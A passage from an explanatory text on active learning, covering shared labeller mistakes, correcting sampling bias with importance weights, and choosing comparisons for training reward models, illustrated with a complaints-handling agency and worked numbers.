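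No method was best on all three datasets. ActiveLab did well on complaints, where it significantly beat the incremental method but not entropy sampling with random workers (p = 0.06). On news, none of the top three methods was significantly better than choosing both texts and workers at random. Each result is an average of only three runs, and with 28 pairs of methods on each dataset, one or two differences would look significant by chance. The two relabelling methods did better overall than the two designed to find the best worker, which is some evidence, though not strong, for getting second labels.

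The prices also affected the comparison. Totakura and colleagues had paid every worker the same rate, but in the replay the most accurate worker cost ten times as much as the least accurate. When they allowed only the three best workers on the news data, CEAL improved a lot and ActiveLab got slightly worse, because buying several expensive answers per text used up its budget.

They also repeated the news experiment with ten machine learning models in place of the workers, as many earlier studies had done. The models were between 56% and 83% accurate. Most methods then stayed level or got worse, and ActiveLab peaked at 88.3%, compared with over 89% with people. The models were trained on the same 500 texts as the classifier, so their labels probably gave it little new information and repeated some of its mistakes. They were ordinary classifiers such as decision trees, so the result is little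 evidence of how well a current language model would work as a labeller.

### Mistakes that every labeller makes

In the news data, all ten workers gave the wrong label to 89 of the 3,000 articles. If they had made their mistakes independently, with an average accuracy of 74%, the expected number of such articles would have been less than 0.01. All the workers were also wrong about 36 of the complaints and 16 of the film plots. Voting among these workers could not correct any of these labels.

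Voting helps less when labellers share mistakes, even when the mistakes are far from unanimous. Suppose the agency's labellers are right 75% of the time overall, but 90% of the time on four-fifths of the complaints and only 15% on the rest, where the instructions define urgency badly. Three votes then raise the accuracy from 75% to 79%, instead of the 84% in the first table, and five votes raise it to 80%. More votes cannot raise it further, because they make the labels for the badly defined fifth less accurate.

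When every worker disagrees with the answer key, the key may also be wrong. One of the 89 articles reported that currency traders were pessimistic about the dollar. Nine workers labelled it "Business" and one "Sports", but its label in the dataset is "World". Most readers would probably agree with the nine. Totakura and colleagues don't say how many of the 89 are like this, so the number of shared mistakes may be lower than 89.

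To find shared mistakes, the agency would need an expert to check some labels that everyone agreed on. If 3% of those labels were wrong, a random sample of 100 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong label. When the expert finds one, the agency should look for similar complaints, since the same misunderstanding has probably affected their labels too.

The remedy depends on why people made the mistake. If the instructions misled them, clearer definitions help, as happened when Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one of their tasks. If labellers lack the knowledge to answer, the agency has to pay for an expert. Asking a different question can sometimes help too. Zhao and colleagues asked workers to name the action in short cooking videos, and the answers were so poor that the classifier got worse as it learned from them, even with relabelling. Asking the workers which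 objects they could see, and inferring the action partly from those, made the labels significantly more accurate.

Totakura and colleagues suggest letting labellers give a second choice when classes overlap. Labellers often marked comedies as dramas and complaints about prepaid cards as complaints about bank accounts. If a labeller chose "bank account" first and "prepaid card" second for a prepaid card complaint, the answer would at least show that the correct class was a close alternative. Totakura and colleagues have not tested this, and there is little research on learning from ranked answers.

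Labellers can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that differences between labellers can carry information, and that selection methods should account for this. For example, a majority vote on complaint A from the first section would hide that billing and delivery are both reasonable answers. Sheng and colleagues kept such information by training on a weighted copy of the item for each label it had received. This generally did better than majority labels when labellers were right 60% of the time, but not when they were right 80%.

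The same problem affects people who judge the output of AI systems. Suppose a language model writes a program that looks tidy but has a flaw only a specialist would notice, and 80% of reviewers prefer it to a plainer program that works. A majority of three reviewers would choose the flawed program 90% of the time, and a majority of five 94%. A reward model trained on those majorities would learn to favour programs with such flaws, and the reviewers' high agreement would make the data look reliable. In cases like this, the money for extra reviewers would be better spent on one specialist or on running both programs.

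## Correcting the bias that selection puts into the training data

An active learner picks unusual complaints on purpose, so its training set looks less like the pool with every round. Because of this sampling bias, a classifier that fits the training set well may do badly on the pool, even if every label is correct.

### How a learner can overlook part of the pool

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give an example of sampling bias that no number of labels will fix. Their items lie along a line in four groups, which hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. For the agency's urgency task, with invented dollar amounts, the groups could look like this:

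| Group | Share of pool | Customer's loss | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | $0 to $100 | Not urgent |
| 2 | 5% | $120 to $170 | Urgent |
| 3 | 5% | $400 to $600 | Not urgent below $500, urgent above |
| 4 | 45% | $900 to $1,000 | Urgent |

The classifier can choose only one threshold and mark everything above it as urgent. The best threshold is about $110, which misclassifies the lower half of group 3, or 2.5% of the pool.

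Suppose the starting labels all come from groups 1 and 4. The learner puts its first threshold midway between them, at about $500, and queries the nearest complaint, which is in group 3. Each answer moves the threshold, but the nearest unlabelled complaint is always in group 3. The learner settles at $500, where it classifies all of group 3 correctly and all of group 2 incorrectly, for an error of 5%. It never queries group 2 because those complaints are far below the threshold, where its predictions have high confidence. Group 3 contains 2,500 complaints, so the agency could use its whole budget of 1,000 answers there without discovering the mistake.

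A larger random sample at the start reduces the risk. The chance that it contains nothing from group 2 is 60% with ten labels and 5% with 60. A random sample of 60 would still miss a group that makes up 0.5% of the pool 74% of the time. Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse with many features, because there are more places where such a group could go unnoticed.

One solution is to keep every plausible classifier under consideration, as the A² algorithm does. Dasgupta points out in *Two faces of active learning* that any threshold between groups 1 and 4 is still plausible after the starting labels. Group 2 is above some of these thresholds and below others, so the learner queries it.

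Dasgupta and Hsu's method sorts the pool into clusters and draws queries at random within each one. When nearly all the labels found in a cluster are the same, the method moves its queries to other clusters. This can go wrong when labels are ambiguous. Suppose one half of the pool has 5% minority labels and the other half is split evenly. The method queries the second half ten times as often, and random sampling would do better if no finer clustering can separate the labels there.

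### Weighting each label by its chance of selection

Importance weighting leaves the selection uneven and corrects for it in training. In the method of Beygelzimer and colleagues, complaints arrive one at a time and the software gives each a probability p of being queried. A random draw decides whether a labeller sees the complaint. If one does, the label counts 1/p times in training. A complaint with p = 0.1 has a one in ten chance of counting ten times, so on average it counts once, like every other complaint. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that the correction is exact because the software sets the probabilities itself.

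In the four-group example, the software might query group 3 with a probability of 20% and everything else with a probability of 1%.

| Group | Complaints | Expected labels | Weight of each label | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,500 | 225 | 100 | 22,500 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 25 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 500 | 5 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 22,500 | 225 | 100 | 22,500 |

The training set now includes group 2, but without weights the learner would still choose the wrong threshold, $500. That threshold gets only the 25 labels from group 2 wrong, while $110 gets 250 labels from group 3 wrong. With weights of 100 for group 2 and 5 for group 3, the weighted errors are 25 × 100 = 2,500 for $500 and 250 × 5 = 1,250 for $110, so the learner chooses $110.

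The disadvantage of these weights is their variance. With these probabilities, the chance that an unlucky draw makes $500 look better is below 1%. If the software queried groups 1, 2 and 4 with a probability of only 0.1%, it would get an average of 2.5 labels from group 2, each with a weight of 1,000. It would have a 29% chance of getting one or none, in which case it would choose $500. The weight of a complaint queried with probability p has a variance of 1/p − 1, which is 1 when p is 50%, 9 when p is 10% and 99 when p is 1%.

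Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that if p, the probability of requesting an example's label, never falls below some minimum p_min, the learner eventually finds the best classifier of its type, whatever the data look like. In the worst case, this takes 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary training, which is 200 times as many for a minimum of 10% and 20,000 times as many for 1%.

A better rule avoids most of this drawback by setting p to the largest difference in loss between any two plausible classifiers on the complaint. If they all make the same prediction, p is zero, and skipping the complaint does no harm because its label could not help choose between them. If they differ a lot, p is high and the weight is low, so no single label can have an outsized effect on the comparison between two classifiers. On images of handwritten 3s and 5s, this rule used less than a third of the 2,000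 labels and performed about as well as training on all of them. A simpler version, with ten decision trees and a minimum p of 10%, needed 66% of the labels.

### Weights for a fixed pool

The agency doesn't receive complaints one at a time. It picks them from a pool, and once it has labelled a complaint it cannot draw it again, so simple inverse weights are no longer correct. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights for this case. If the pool has N items and the agency buys M labels, the weight of the m-th label is

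v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where q is the probability with which the software picked that item at that step. Under random sampling, q would be 1/(N − m + 1), and every weight would be 1. For the agency's first query, a complaint with ten times the random chance of selection gets a weight of 0.12, and one with a fifth of the random chance gets 4.9. If the agency labelled the whole pool, all the weights would be 1, as they should be. Farquhar and colleagues call the resulting estimate of the classifier's error LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator. An earlier version without the levelling gave early queries more weight than late ones for no good reason.

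Every unlabelled item must have some chance of being selected. Standard uncertainty sampling fails this condition because it always selects the item with the highest score. If the software never queries group 2, no weighting of the other labels can show that the $500 threshold has an error of 5% rather than zero.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to meet the condition. The software can turn the scores into probabilities, so that high-scoring items are more likely, but not certain, to be picked. Or it can make a fixed share of the queries at random and use the rest on the top-scoring item. The second method is easy to add to any system but works badly with the weights. If 10% of the agency's queries are random, those 100 labels get weights of about 10, while the 900 top-scoring ones get about 0.01. The weighted training set is then little better than 100 random labels. Spreading the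 targeted queries over many high-scoring complaints avoids this.

The weights also depend on how good the scores were when the software made each query. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) notes that the software cannot revise early weights, so a few badly chosen probabilities at the start can greatly increase the variance of the final estimate.

### Why neural networks may do better without the correction

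Few researchers correct for this bias when they use neural networks. Farquhar and colleagues looked at 15 highly cited papers on active learning for images and found that only two mentioned the bias, and neither corrected it. Their experiments suggest that leaving it uncorrected does little harm.

In linear regression, the weights gave nearly the best possible fit from only a few labels. Farquhar and colleagues then trained a network with about 80,000 parameters on handwritten digits, with unbalanced classes and some wrong labels. The weights removed the bias from the estimated error without adding variance, but the networks trained with them had slightly higher test losses and lower accuracy. In variations on this experiment, the weights either did the same small harm or made no clear difference.

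Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to a second bias, which comes from overfitting. A flexible network fits its training labels too closely, so its training error is lower than its error on new items. Active learning biases the training error upwards because it selects items that are harder than average. When the two biases are of similar size, they partly cancel, and correcting only one increases the total bias. Linear regression hardly overfits, so it has little overfitting bias to offset the selection bias.

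A later test casts doubt on this explanation. In *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) used networks that adjust their depth to the amount of data and overfit less than standard networks. The correction should have helped these networks if the explanation were right, but it made almost no difference to the test loss on nine regression datasets. Murray and colleagues suggest that the weights reduce the bias but add about as much variance. This would also explain why the weights help linear models, which need few labels to fit well.

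Another, simpler reason may be that once a network fits every training label almost perfectly, little error is left for the weights to multiply. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports results on small image classifiers consistent with earlier work, in which weights had a strong effect early in training that then faded.

The agency should therefore use weights if it trains a simple classifier on a few features, and probably leave them out if it trains a large network. These experiments all used small networks, so they are weaker evidence about a language model that the agency adapts to its complaints. The agency should record the selection probabilities either way. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the weights for measuring the error of a finished model, when overfitting to the labels is no longer a problem. *Scaling Up Active Testing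 to Large Language Models* (2025) and *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) build on the weights for this purpose.

### Including the chance of an answer

A complaint enters the training set only if the software selects it and a labeller answers. If p is the query probability and r is the response probability, the complaint's weight should be 1/(p × r).

Suppose the agency gets the same response rates as in Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan's replay, 97% for the easiest tenth of complaints and 83% for the hardest, and queries 10% of its 5,000 hardest complaints. It gets 415 labels from 500 queries. If each label has a weight of 1/p = 10, the labels represent only 4,150 complaints. Including the response rate raises the weight to 1/(0.1 × 0.83), or about 12, so the labels represent all 5,000. For the easiest complaints, this adjustment raises the weights by only about 3%.

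The adjustment is much larger for the 2,000 scanned letters, which labellers answer 2% of the time. Querying 10% of them would produce about four labels, each with a weight of 500. The agency would also have to estimate the 2% from about four answers in 200 queries, and the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.5% to 5%. The correct weight could therefore be anywhere from 200 to 1,800. (The optimistic estimates that Robinson and colleagues use to choose queries would be wrong here, because they would make the weights too small.)

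The agency also needs to count every attempt when it calculates r. If it sends each skipped complaint to a second labeller, r is the chance that at least one of the two answers. For the hardest complaints, the second attempt would raise r from 83% to 97% if the two labellers abstain independently.

Whether these weights work depends on why answers are missing. Robinson and colleagues use the standard statistical categories:

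- Missing completely at random. A labeller reads complaints in random order and leaves some unread at the end of the day. Every complaint has the same r, so the training set is smaller but no less representative.
- Missing at random, which is a misleading name. The response probability varies, but only with features that the agency has recorded, such as the length of a complaint. Weighting by 1/r corrects for this.
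- Missing not at random. The response probability also depends on something unrecorded, which may be the correct label itself.

Weighting fails in the last case. Suppose 200 complaints have the same recorded details and half of them are fraud. Labellers answer 90% of the queries about the honest mistakes but only 45% of those about fraud, because fraud cases require an extra form. The agency receives 90 "not fraud" labels and 45 "fraud" labels. The software can calculate only the overall response rate, 135 of 200, so it gives every label the same weight of 200/135, or 1.48. The classifier therefore estimates that 33% of such complaints are fraud, when the true figure is 50%.

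A supervisor can correct this bias by labelling some of the skipped complaints. Of the 65 that labellers skipped, 55 are fraud. If the supervisor labels a random 13 of them, about 11 will be fraud, and each of the 13 labels gets a weight of 5. The 135 original labels keep a weight of 1. The weighted total for fraud is then 45 + 11 × 5 = 100, which is correct. But the supervisor has to answer every query, or the same problem returns.

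### Wrong labels with large weights

Weights change the effect of labelling errors in two ways. In the first section's example, borderline complaints were 10% of the pool but 80% of the training set, and about 290 of the 1,000 labels were wrong. If the software drew these complaints at random within each type, the 800 borderline labels would each represent 6.25 complaints in the pool, and the 200 plain labels would each represent 225.

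Weighting reduces the overall share of wrong labels from 29% to 8%, the same as under random sampling. But the ten wrong labels among the 200 plain complaints now account for more than half of that 8%, and each counts as much as 36 labels on borderline complaints. If the labellers were no better than the crowd workers studied by Totakura and colleagues, who were wrong about 21% of the time on financial complaints, 42 of the 200 labels could be wrong instead of ten.

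The agency can limit the damage by capping the weights, often called clipping, or by choosing more of its queries at random. The table compares these options. The effective sample size in the last column is roughly the number of equally weighted labels that would give an equally precise estimate. It equals the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights.

| Method | Borderline share of total weight | Wrong labels' share of total weight | Borderline labels that one plain label outweighs | Effective sample size |
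|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 80% | 29% | 1 | 1,000 |
| Weights capped at 100 | 20% | 11% | 16 | 308 |
| Full weights | 10% | 8% | 36 | 246 |
| Half the queries random, full weights | 10% | 8% | 11 | 550 |

Clipping the weights reduces variance but brings back some of the bias. Making half the queries random keeps the correct proportions and more than doubles the effective sample size, but it yields 250 fewer labels for borderline complaints. If a share s of the queries is random, no weight can exceed 1/s times the average, so when half are random, no label counts more than twice as much as it would under random sampling.

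The agency should first get second opinions on the labels with the largest weights. Checking all 200 plain labels would take a fifth of its budget. Checking only those that contradict the classifier would take less, but it would miss any mistake the classifier had already learned.

### Calibration and balance between classes and groups

A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the complaints to which it gives a 20% chance of fraud are fraudulent. Selecting complaints by their text doesn't change how likely any given complaint is to be fraud, so a flexible enough classifier can stay calibrated without weights. A simple classifier may give the same probability to complaints with different chances of fraud. That probability is an average over those complaints, and selection changes the average.

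Suppose 1,000 complaints contain the word "unauthorised", and the simple classifier treats them all alike. Of these, 800 are routine, with a fraud rate of 10%, and 200 are confusing, with a fraud rate of 60%, so the overall rate is 20%. If a committee of larger models selects all the confusing complaints for labelling but only a tenth of the routine ones, the training set contains 128 fraud cases among 280 labels. The classifier would then give every such complaint a 46% chance of fraud. Weighting the routine labels by ten brings the estimate back to 20%.

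Farquhar and colleagues expect the correction to matter more when classes are very unequal, but wrong labels also matter more in that case. If 1% of the pool, or 500 cases, is fraud, a single plain billing complaint mislabelled as fraud and given a weight of 225 would make the fraud class look 45% larger.

Weighting can restore a group's share of the training data, but it can't supply the missing labels. Suppose 10% of complaints come from people writing in a second language, and labellers answer 60% of queries about these complaints and 95% of queries about the rest. If queries are chosen at random, the group's complaints will make up 6.6% of the labelled data. Weighting raises that share to 10%, but the agency still has only 60 labels from the group for every 1,000 queries, so the classifier may remain less accurate for these customers. Querying more of their complaints, or using labellers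 who can read them more easily, would help more than weighting.

Sometimes the agency will not want its training data to match the pool's proportions. If it uses DIRECT to collect extra fraud cases, full weights would bring fraud back down to 1% of the training data. The agency could instead train without weights and adjust the classifier's probabilities afterward to match the pool. It would have to base that adjustment on the weighted labels from the campaign, because its 200 random pilot complaints would contain only about two fraud cases.

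## Choosing comparisons for people to judge when training a reward model

Suppose the agency starts using a language model to draft replies to complaints, and wants to train a reward model to score the drafts. Its staff read two drafts for the same complaint and pick the better one. Each comparison is a query, so choosing a query means choosing a complaint and a pair of drafts. The agency has no correct answers to check the staff's choices against, because the reward model is supposed to learn what people prefer.

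### The information in one comparison

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which is the choice model from the robot experiments applied to two options. It gives each draft a reward r, and the probability that a person prefers draft 1 to draft 2 is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

As before, p is 50% when the rewards are equal and 95% when draft 1's reward is higher by 3. Since p depends only on the difference between the rewards, we cannot work out the rewards themselves from comparisons.

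As Liu and colleagues explain, a language model already turns each draft into a long list of numbers, called features (4,096 of them in the model LLaMA 7B), and a simple reward model is a weighted sum of those features. If Δφ is the difference between two drafts' features, the information that one comparison provides about the weights is

p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ

The overall size of this matrix is p(1 − p) multiplied by the sum of the squared feature differences. The first factor measures how hard the choice is to predict. It is 0.25 when people would split evenly between the two drafts and 0.0475 when 95% would choose the same one. The second factor measures how much the drafts differ, and it is zero when they are identical.

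Suppose the reward model has only two features, how completely a draft answers the complaint and how brief it is, and both have a weight of 1.

| Pair of drafts | Difference in completeness | Difference in brevity | p | p(1 − p) | Squared difference | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly reworded | 0.1 | −0.1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
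| One complete but long, one brief but incomplete | 2 | −2 | 50% | 0.25 | 8 | 2 |
| One better in both respects | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.105 | 2 | 0.21 |

The first three pairs are all ties, but only the third is worth asking about, because a person who chooses between a complete draft and a brief one shows how they weigh completeness against brevity. Volume removal failed as an acquisition score because it gives high scores to pairs of identical drafts, and a choice between those shows nothing about the person's preferences.

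The formula doesn't account for what the software has already learned. When the plausible reward models give similar predictions, information gain is roughly ½p(1 − p)s², where s is the standard deviation of the reward difference they predict. If they all predict the same difference, s is zero and the query provides no information, as with the ambiguous complaints. A near-tie is therefore a good query only while the models' predictions still differ on which draft is better, or by how much.

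Pairs with a fairly clear winner can be more informative than close ones, because their features differ more. If two drafts differ in a single feature with a weight of 1, the information from a comparison is d²p(1 − p), where d is the size of the difference and p is the probability that a person chooses a given draft. The information is 0.01 when d is 0.2, rises to a peak of 0.44 when d is 2.4, and falls to 0.17 when d is 5. At the peak, about 92% of people would choose the same draft.

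D-optimal design avoids near-repeats within a batch of queries by making the determinant of the batch's total information as large as possible. Suppose the agency starts with one unit of information about completeness and one about brevity, so the determinant is 1. A comparison that adds a unit about completeness raises it to 2. A second comparison of the same kind would raise it only to 3, while one about brevity would raise it to 4. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses such a design to select batches of comparisons between an AI agent's recorded behaviours, so that several people can answer at once. With this design, the paper's algorithm matched a simpler version while using far fewer queries.

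Christiano and colleagues (2017) used a cruder score in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early paper on neural reward models. They trained several reward models and selected the comparisons on which the models' predictions varied most. In some tasks, this gave worse results than choosing comparisons at random.

### The case for near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, want a reward model that identifies the better answer in every pair in the pool. This requires only the sign of the reward difference between the two answers, not its size. Their software maintains a confidence interval for each difference. An interval entirely above or below zero shows which answer is better, however wide it is, so the software should select pairs whose intervals still contain zero for people to judge.

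The simpler method scores each pair by the half-width of its interval minus the size of the estimated difference, then asks people to judge the pair with the highest score.

| Pair | Estimated difference | Interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 to 5.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.6 to 1.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 |

A method that selects the widest interval would query pair A, whose winner is already clear. Uncertainty sampling would query pair C, whose difference is closest to zero but already known to within 0.1. Zhao and Jun's rule would query pair B.

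They also derive the best way to divide a budget among pairs. If z is a pair's feature difference, θ is the true weights and λ is the share of queries that each pair receives, the design chooses λ to minimise

max over z of √(zᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ z) / |zᵀθ|

H(λ) is the information from the whole allocation, so the numerator is proportional to the width of the pair's interval. The denominator is the pair's true reward difference. Standard designs minimise only the numerator, so they treat a wide interval as equally bad whether the reward difference is large or small. Zhao and Jun prove that the main term in the number of labels their method needs is proportional to the square of the minimised ratio. If no pair in the pool is more one-sided than 95 to 5, that square is at most 2.6 times the corresponding quantity in a lower bound for any reliable method.

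The true weights are unknown, so the algorithm estimates them in rounds and drops pairs as it settles them. Its final guarantee does not hold for labels from queries that it chose using earlier answers. It therefore repeats the queries from all its rounds at the end and fits the reward model to the new answers, which roughly doubles the number of queries.

The possible saving in answers is largest when a few pairs are much closer in reward than the rest. Suppose a pool has 100 pairs with nothing in common, of which 99 have a reward difference of 1 and the last has a difference of 0.1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a method that narrows every interval equally needs 100/0.1² = 10,000 answers. Zhao and Jun's rule needs 100 + 1/0.1² = 200, because it stops selecting the 99 easy pairs.

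Zhao and Jun tested their simpler method on Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. A small language model supplied the features, and training adjusted only the weights on those features, in batches of 50 comparisons. Over 50 runs, the method consistently produced more accurate reward models than five alternatives, including random sampling. D-optimal design did well early on and then levelled off, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. The reward models also picked the best of eight new answers, and two larger reward models scored the picks. Zhao and Jun's method scored highest at every budget, though some of the differences could have been due to chance.

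In an artificial test of the full design, 40 of 100 pairs were close and differed in much the same way. Uncertainty sampling, which asks about the closest pairs, used its queries on those 40 and learned little about the other 60. It did much worse than every other method, including random sampling.

Near-ties matter most when the items share no features. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated 100 items, each with its own hidden score. A result for one item gives no direct information about the others, and the squared feature difference is the same for every pair, so a query's value depends only on p(1 − p). Their method runs a chess-style tournament that pairs items by their estimated p(1 − p). It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing, the usual approach, needed more than 17,500 to outperform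 it.

The simulated judges could also declare a tie, which they did a third of the time when two items were equal and 12% of the time when the items' scores were one standard deviation apart. The software counted a tie as half a win for each item, so ties were useful evidence, like "About Equal" answers in the robot simulations.

### The case for clear gaps

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) recommend nearly the opposite. They had 30 language models, from very small to large, answer each of about 60,000 prompts. A reward model estimated the quality of each answer and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a selection method picked two answers to compare. Another language model, acting as the judge, scored each of the two from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average won.

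Their two new methods choose pairs of answers that are likely to differ greatly in quality. DRTS draws two random samples from the plausible rewards, then pairs the best answer under one sample with the worst under the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality, so it favours answers whose quality is uncertain as well as answers that seem very good or very bad.

Melikidze and colleagues used each set of comparisons to train a reward model, which they tested on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They also used each set to train a language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones without a separate reward model. The table shows the improvement over the untrained starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

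| Method | Pair selected | Language model, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRTS | Probably the best and the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Random | Any two answers | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| DTS | Two answers that are probably good | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DeltaQwen | Always the same large and small model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

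The researchers treat differences below 0.008 in the language model column and 0.02 in the reward model column as noise. For the language model, methods that seek gaps gained more than twice as much as random selection, and choosing the most uncertain pairs gained only about a third as much. For the reward model, seeking gaps still helped, but much less, and choosing the most uncertain pairs did about as well as choosing at random.

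With gap-seeking methods, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better language models than 60,000 random ones, but reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full dataset. Random selection worked fairly well for reward models, and Melikidze and colleagues infer that reward models benefit more from variety than from large gaps.

Most of the language model's improvement was on two of the four benchmarks, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. On a test of following instructions, DeltaUCB did no better than random selection.

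DeltaQwen, in the last row of the table, uses no judge. It always pairs an answer from a model with 32 billion parameters with one from a model with 0.6 billion, and treats the larger model's answer as better. This gave the best language model in the table and by far the worst reward model. Much of the benefit of using pairs with a clear gap in quality in DPO may therefore come from the answers themselves rather than from anyone's judgement of them.

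Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested another method that favours large gaps in predicted reward. It first selected the prompts on which the language model was least certain what to write, then the pairs of answers with the largest gaps. All the answers came from the model in training, not from 30 different models. The labels came from reward models and from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Across tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, the method gave no consistent improvement over choosing pairs at random, and each round took about 20 times as long.

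Answers from a single model are probably similar, so even the largest gap between them may be small. Oh and colleagues offer a related explanation, that random pairs work well because a model's own answers are already good enough training material. They tested one selection method on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so results could differ with other methods or much larger models.

Active selection did help prevent failures. When Oh and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-2B to be harmless, some runs with random pairs badly damaged its general abilities. With two of the judges, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 10 to 12 points when pairs were random, but hardly changed when they were actively selected. The differences were much smaller for stronger starting models.

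### Why both recommendations can be right

Zhao and Jun choose which prompts to ask about, with one fixed pair of answers for each prompt, while Melikidze and colleagues ask about every prompt and choose which answers to pair. An agency could do both by pairing drafts that differ substantially and then asking about the pairs whose winner is still in doubt.

They also have different goals. Zhao and Jun want the reward model to get every pair right, including close ones, and it cannot learn those only from comparisons where one answer is much better. DPO trains the language model directly on the answers people compare, so if both are excellent, the model learns to avoid one excellent answer. If one is excellent and the other poor, it learns to write more like the first and less like the second.

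Zhao and Jun assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so labels for a close pair are noisy but correct on average, and collecting more of them will eventually identify the winner. A language-model judge that scores each answer separately would probably give much the same scores if run again. Its scores for close pairs may reflect a consistent bias, such as one towards longer answers, which more labels from the same judge would not correct.

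Human indifference is a serious problem for methods that select near-ties. If people prefer one draft by 51% to 49%, establishing that preference takes nearly 10,000 votes when only votes on that pair are used. Zhao and Jun's theory assumes that no pair is exactly tied. An exact tie would cause the noise-seeking that Zhu and Nowak described, because its interval would always contain zero. Zhu and Nowak's remedy should work here if the software stops querying a pair once its whole interval lies within, say, 0.2 of zero.

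Methods that look for pairs with a clear gap mostly avoid pairs that people are indifferent between, but the agency then pays for answers it could have predicted. If the reward model correctly gives one draft a 95% chance of being preferred, the person's choice provides at most 0.29 bits of information, and much of that is noise. Such a comparison is useful mainly when the model's prediction might be wrong.

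### What human agreement rates imply

How often people disagree gives a rough limit on how much near-ties can help. If two people independently judge the same pair, each with probability p of choosing the first draft, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average of p(1 − p) over a set of comparisons is half the disagreement rate.

Freedman and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% to 37%, which imply an average p(1 − p) of about 0.12 to 0.19. The maximum is 0.25, so ordinary comparisons are already fairly close to ties by this measure. Asking only about perfect ties would multiply the first factor of the information formula by 1.4 to 2.2. Any larger gain has to come from the second factor, which means choosing drafts that differ in ways the reward model has not yet learned about.

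This calculation assumes that people share the same preferences and differ only by chance. If half the agency's staff always prefer warm replies and the other half always prefer brief ones, they will split evenly on many pairs even though each person's choice is predictable. The agency could distinguish this kind of split from chance by showing the same people some of the same pairs a few weeks later. The split comes from different preferences if individuals repeat their choices, and from indifference or an inability to judge the drafts if their choices change.

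### Tests with simulated and real judges

Zhou and Bıyık (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared choosing queries at random with choosing them by information gain on 12 control tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk or twirl a pen. Each reward model started with eight labelled comparisons and could receive up to 60 more. Simulated judges preferred the behaviour with the higher true reward in all but about 5% to 15% of comparisons.

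Zhou and Bıyık tried five ways of producing the plausible reward models needed to calculate information gain. The next table shows how much active selection sped up learning, measured by how well the reward model predicted choices over the whole run.

| Source of the plausible reward models | Gain over random queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
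| Laplace approximation around one network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling only the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF, their own method | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

PreferenceEKF restricts the network's weights to a few hundred directions and updates its estimate after every answer. PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling learned best overall, but they gained little from choosing queries actively rather than at random. PreferenceEKF with random queries scored about 0.04 higher than the five networks with actively chosen queries, so a better way to represent uncertainty helped more than better queries.

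The acquisition score also mattered. When Zhou and Bıyık replaced information gain with entropy or with disagreement between models, active selection no longer beat random queries for either of the two strongest methods. When they used the reward models to train controllers, all the methods led to similar performance, so a reward model that predicts choices better does not necessarily produce better behaviour.

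Zhou and Bıyık then repeated the experiment with labels from real crowd workers. No method learned to predict the workers' choices well, and active selection did not beat random queries with any method. They think this is because the workers had different preferences, while the reward models assume a single set. This fits the simulations by Keswani and colleagues, in which shifting preferences removed most of BALD's advantage.

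Other studies with people have had more success, under more controlled conditions. In *CRED* (2026), 25 participants compared robot behaviours on a tabletop task and a navigation task. On the tabletop task, rewards learned from *CRED*'s questions had a median correlation of 0.97 with the true reward, which the task instructions defined, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods. *Asking Smarter Questions* also gave its participants the objectives for a robot carrying coffee, including keeping the mug upright and staying away from a laptop. Instructions like these remove most of the differences in values that may have made the methods fail on the crowd labels, so these studies are weak evidence that the methods work when people express their own preferences.

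The agency could reproduce some of that control by writing down what a good reply should do before asking anyone to compare drafts. This would make the choices easier to learn from, but the reward model would then learn the agency's policy rather than what customers or staff would have preferred without it.

### Using scarce human judgement on outputs that are hard to judge

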